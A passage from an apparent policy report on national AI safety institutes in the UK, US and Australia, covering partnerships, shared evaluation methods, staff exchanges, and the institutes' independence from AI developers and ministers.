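| Private evaluators | Specialist skills at short notice | They may also want work from developers |
| Other countries' institutes | Tested methods and a second opinion | Confidentiality terms may stop them sharing results |

The division of work follows from what each body already knows. An AI tester can measure how well a model answers questions about nuclear material but cannot judge which answers would help someone build a weapon. H.R. 9363 would therefore require the centre's director to consult the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, as well as the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The director would also have to seek the views of academics and companies.

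Australia shares out research in a similar way. CSIRO leads the project on human oversight, with help from the institute and British partners. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit, is the partner in the work on interacting agents. The UK institute can fund such work on a larger scale, with more than £15 million in grants. One of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, also leads a laboratory at Oxford.

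An institute that gives work to partners needs enough in-house expertise to judge the results. If a contractor reports that a model solved 12 of 50 tasks, someone at the institute has to read the transcripts and check whether the tools worked. One good tester can check several contractors' results, which an institute with no testers would have to accept without checking.

The International Network launched in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. It has grown through meetings, joint exercises and shared guidance, but it doesn't replace the national institutes. Members' own staff do the testing, as they did in the joint exercise on agents. A country can take part before its own institute is running. Australia, a founding member, planned to attend the Network's meeting in San Diego on December 4–5, 2025, nine days after announcing its institute and months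 before the institute could start testing.

Shared methods save the most when a test is expensive to build. Suppose that ten institutes want the same test of agents, which takes 60 person-weeks to build. Ten separate versions take 600 person-weeks. If one institute builds it and the other nine spend five weeks each adapting it, the total is

60 + 9 × 5 = 105 person-weeks.

The UK institute has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes covering testing methods, expertise and intelligence about advanced AI. H.R. 9363 would allow the US centre to exchange staff with similar bodies in countries not listed as adversaries. A tester who spends six months in London could bring back practical knowledge that doesn't get into methods papers, such as which warning signs turn out to be harmless.

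A small institute can't rely entirely on other institutes' tests and findings. A developer that gives Britain an unreleased model hasn't agreed to show it to Australia, and the British institute may not be free to share what it found. A foreign institute is also unlikely to check whether a chatbot gives correct advice about Australian welfare payments. Copying a test also copies any mistakes in it, so if ten institutes use a test that refers to a missing file, all ten will underestimate the model, and their agreement will make the wrong result look well confirmed.

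An institute with seven testers would probably gain the most from a large partner by adopting its tests, repeating a sample of them on models that anyone can obtain, and spending the time saved on products and languages that nobody abroad will examine.

### Independence from developers

The UK institute counts early access to models, and "privileged access" to how companies develop them, among its resources. The government funds the institute, but it depends on the companies it tests for this access. An institute that has told its minister how valuable early access is may hesitate over a report that could lead a company to withdraw it.

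A developer can put pressure on an institute without threatening it. Suppose four developers give an institute early access, and one complains that a draft report is unfair. If that company withdrew, the institute would lose a quarter of its pre-release work. The director might soften a paragraph without being asked, and the public would never know. The institute is less exposed to this pressure if it can also test the released product through an account it pays for, because it can then publish a critical result without relying on the company for evidence.

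PM&C accepts much of this dependence. It argues that the government has to work closely with developers because they can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks better than anyone else. It also found that OpenAI's first disclosure of the June incident was inadequate in timing and method, and recommended that the government consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a set time. A reporting duty would reduce the dependence by requiring companies to provide some of the information they now give voluntarily.

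The review also recommends that Australia encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country. It expects this to give the government more leverage, but it could do the opposite, because a government that has spent a year persuading a company to open a laboratory in Sydney will not want its own institute to embarrass that company.

Staff also move between AI companies and the institute. The UK institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Such experience is hard to get outside AI companies, and someone who has trained frontier models will know which results look wrong and which questions a company would rather not answer.

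Hiring testers who have worked for AI developers creates conflicts of interest. A former employee may still own shares in the company or be friends with the people whose work is being tested. Moves from the institute to developers can be more troublesome, since a tester who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to be lenient. These conflicts don't show that any particular person has acted badly, and banning developers' former staff would leave an institute with few experts.

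PM&C wants more movement of staff between government and frontier companies, and suggests that the government explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements. Secondments need tighter rules than ordinary hiring, because the person expects to return to their employer. Australia's institute has a starting point, as its permanent staff come under the public service's rules on security and conflicts of interest. But those rules were not written for people who may get a job offer from one company while they are handling a rival's unreleased model.

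At a minimum, testers should sell any shares in the companies they test, tell the institute when they begin talking to one about a job, and stay away from a former employer's models for a year or two. The last rule is difficult for a small team to follow. If three of seven testers came from Google DeepMind, only four could work on its next model. The institute could let the other three advise on methods and have someone with no connection to the company grade the answers and sign the report.

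### Independence from ministers

All three institutes are within their governments' chains of command. In Australia, the division head cleared both released submissions before they went to ministers. If the institute's findings take the same route, the branch head and the division head must both clear a tester's warning, and either may worry about how it will look. This review mostly serves to catch mistakes, but it becomes a problem when the warning concerns a product the department has been promoting.

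Australia's plan makes the National AI Centre the main channel for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public. The centre's job is to help businesses adopt AI safely, and it already has the contacts. But because it encourages adoption, it may soften the institute's warnings. The institute should publish its full findings itself and let the centre write the practical advice.

Being close to ministers has advantages too. The UK institute advertises its backing from the prime minister's office, and its director used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Companies are more likely to respond to such a body, and ministers are more likely to read its reports. Ministers can properly set the budget and decide which risks matter most to the country, as long as they leave the results and the publication date to the testers.

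### The White House and the US centre

The US centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, has been acting director since.

While the director's post is vacant, an acting head with another full-time job has less time to settle a dispute with a developer, and specialists may not want to join before they know who will lead them. The centre has also lost other staff. H.R. 9363 would require a director within three months of enactment, but it sets no fixed term and doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal, so it wouldn't prevent another firing like the one in April.

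Under the administration's October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House were to report to Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a White House official's view that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. By November, two former officials were telling the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

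The explanation is plausible because the centre is only one of several agencies involved in reviewing models before release, and going through the Commerce Department could delay a serious finding by days. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics worry that politics will influence decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The choice of supervisors gives this concern some weight, because the centre's staff would answer to Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told it to pause its public reports in June.

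The informal arrangement makes matters worse, because if a report is suppressed, a congressional committee will have difficulty finding out who stopped it. The centre formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, but two White House officials help run it, and in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

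The White House could get better coordination without taking over supervision of the centre. H.R. 9363 would give the centre's director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre would stay in NIST, and its publications would go through the same kind of internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, where practicable. Warnings would reach the president's advisers as fast as they would under White House supervision, and scientists would still check the reports. The bill would be stronger if it also required officials to record any request to change or delay a finding.

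### How an outsider can judge an institute

A large budget by itself is weak evidence for judging an institute, since the institute can spend it on offices and conferences. Its actions are better evidence, and outsiders can see most of them.

| What to look for | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A permanent head who stays for years | Acting heads and sudden departures |
| Technical staff | Yearly figures for staff and vacancies | Speeches about "world-class expertise" without a number |
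| Own testing | Reports that name the model, budget and settings | Only joint projects in which partners ran the tests |
| Speed | Results before release or within weeks | Results after a newer model has replaced the one tested |
| Distance from developers | Criticism of a company that provides access | Praise for partners and criticism only of companies that don't cooperate |
| Distance from ministers | A finding that is awkward for the government | Reports that stop without a reason |
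| Conflicts of interest | Published rules on shares, secondments and later jobs | No answer when someone asks who tested a former employer's model |

No single sign is decisive, because a new institute may have little to publish and secret work can be excellent. Several bad signs that last for a year are harder to excuse. The US centre now has at least two bad signs, in its leadership and its halted reports, although its earlier work shows that its staff could do the job.

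Australia's institute is too new for a firm judgement, but it can be assessed against what its government promised. Ayres (2025), the industry minister who announced the institute, promised technical assessments, published research and transparency. Charlton expected results from the CSIRO project before the end of 2026. The most informative document would be a report on a named frontier model that the institute's own staff had tested, with enough detail for the British or Canadian institute to repeat the work.
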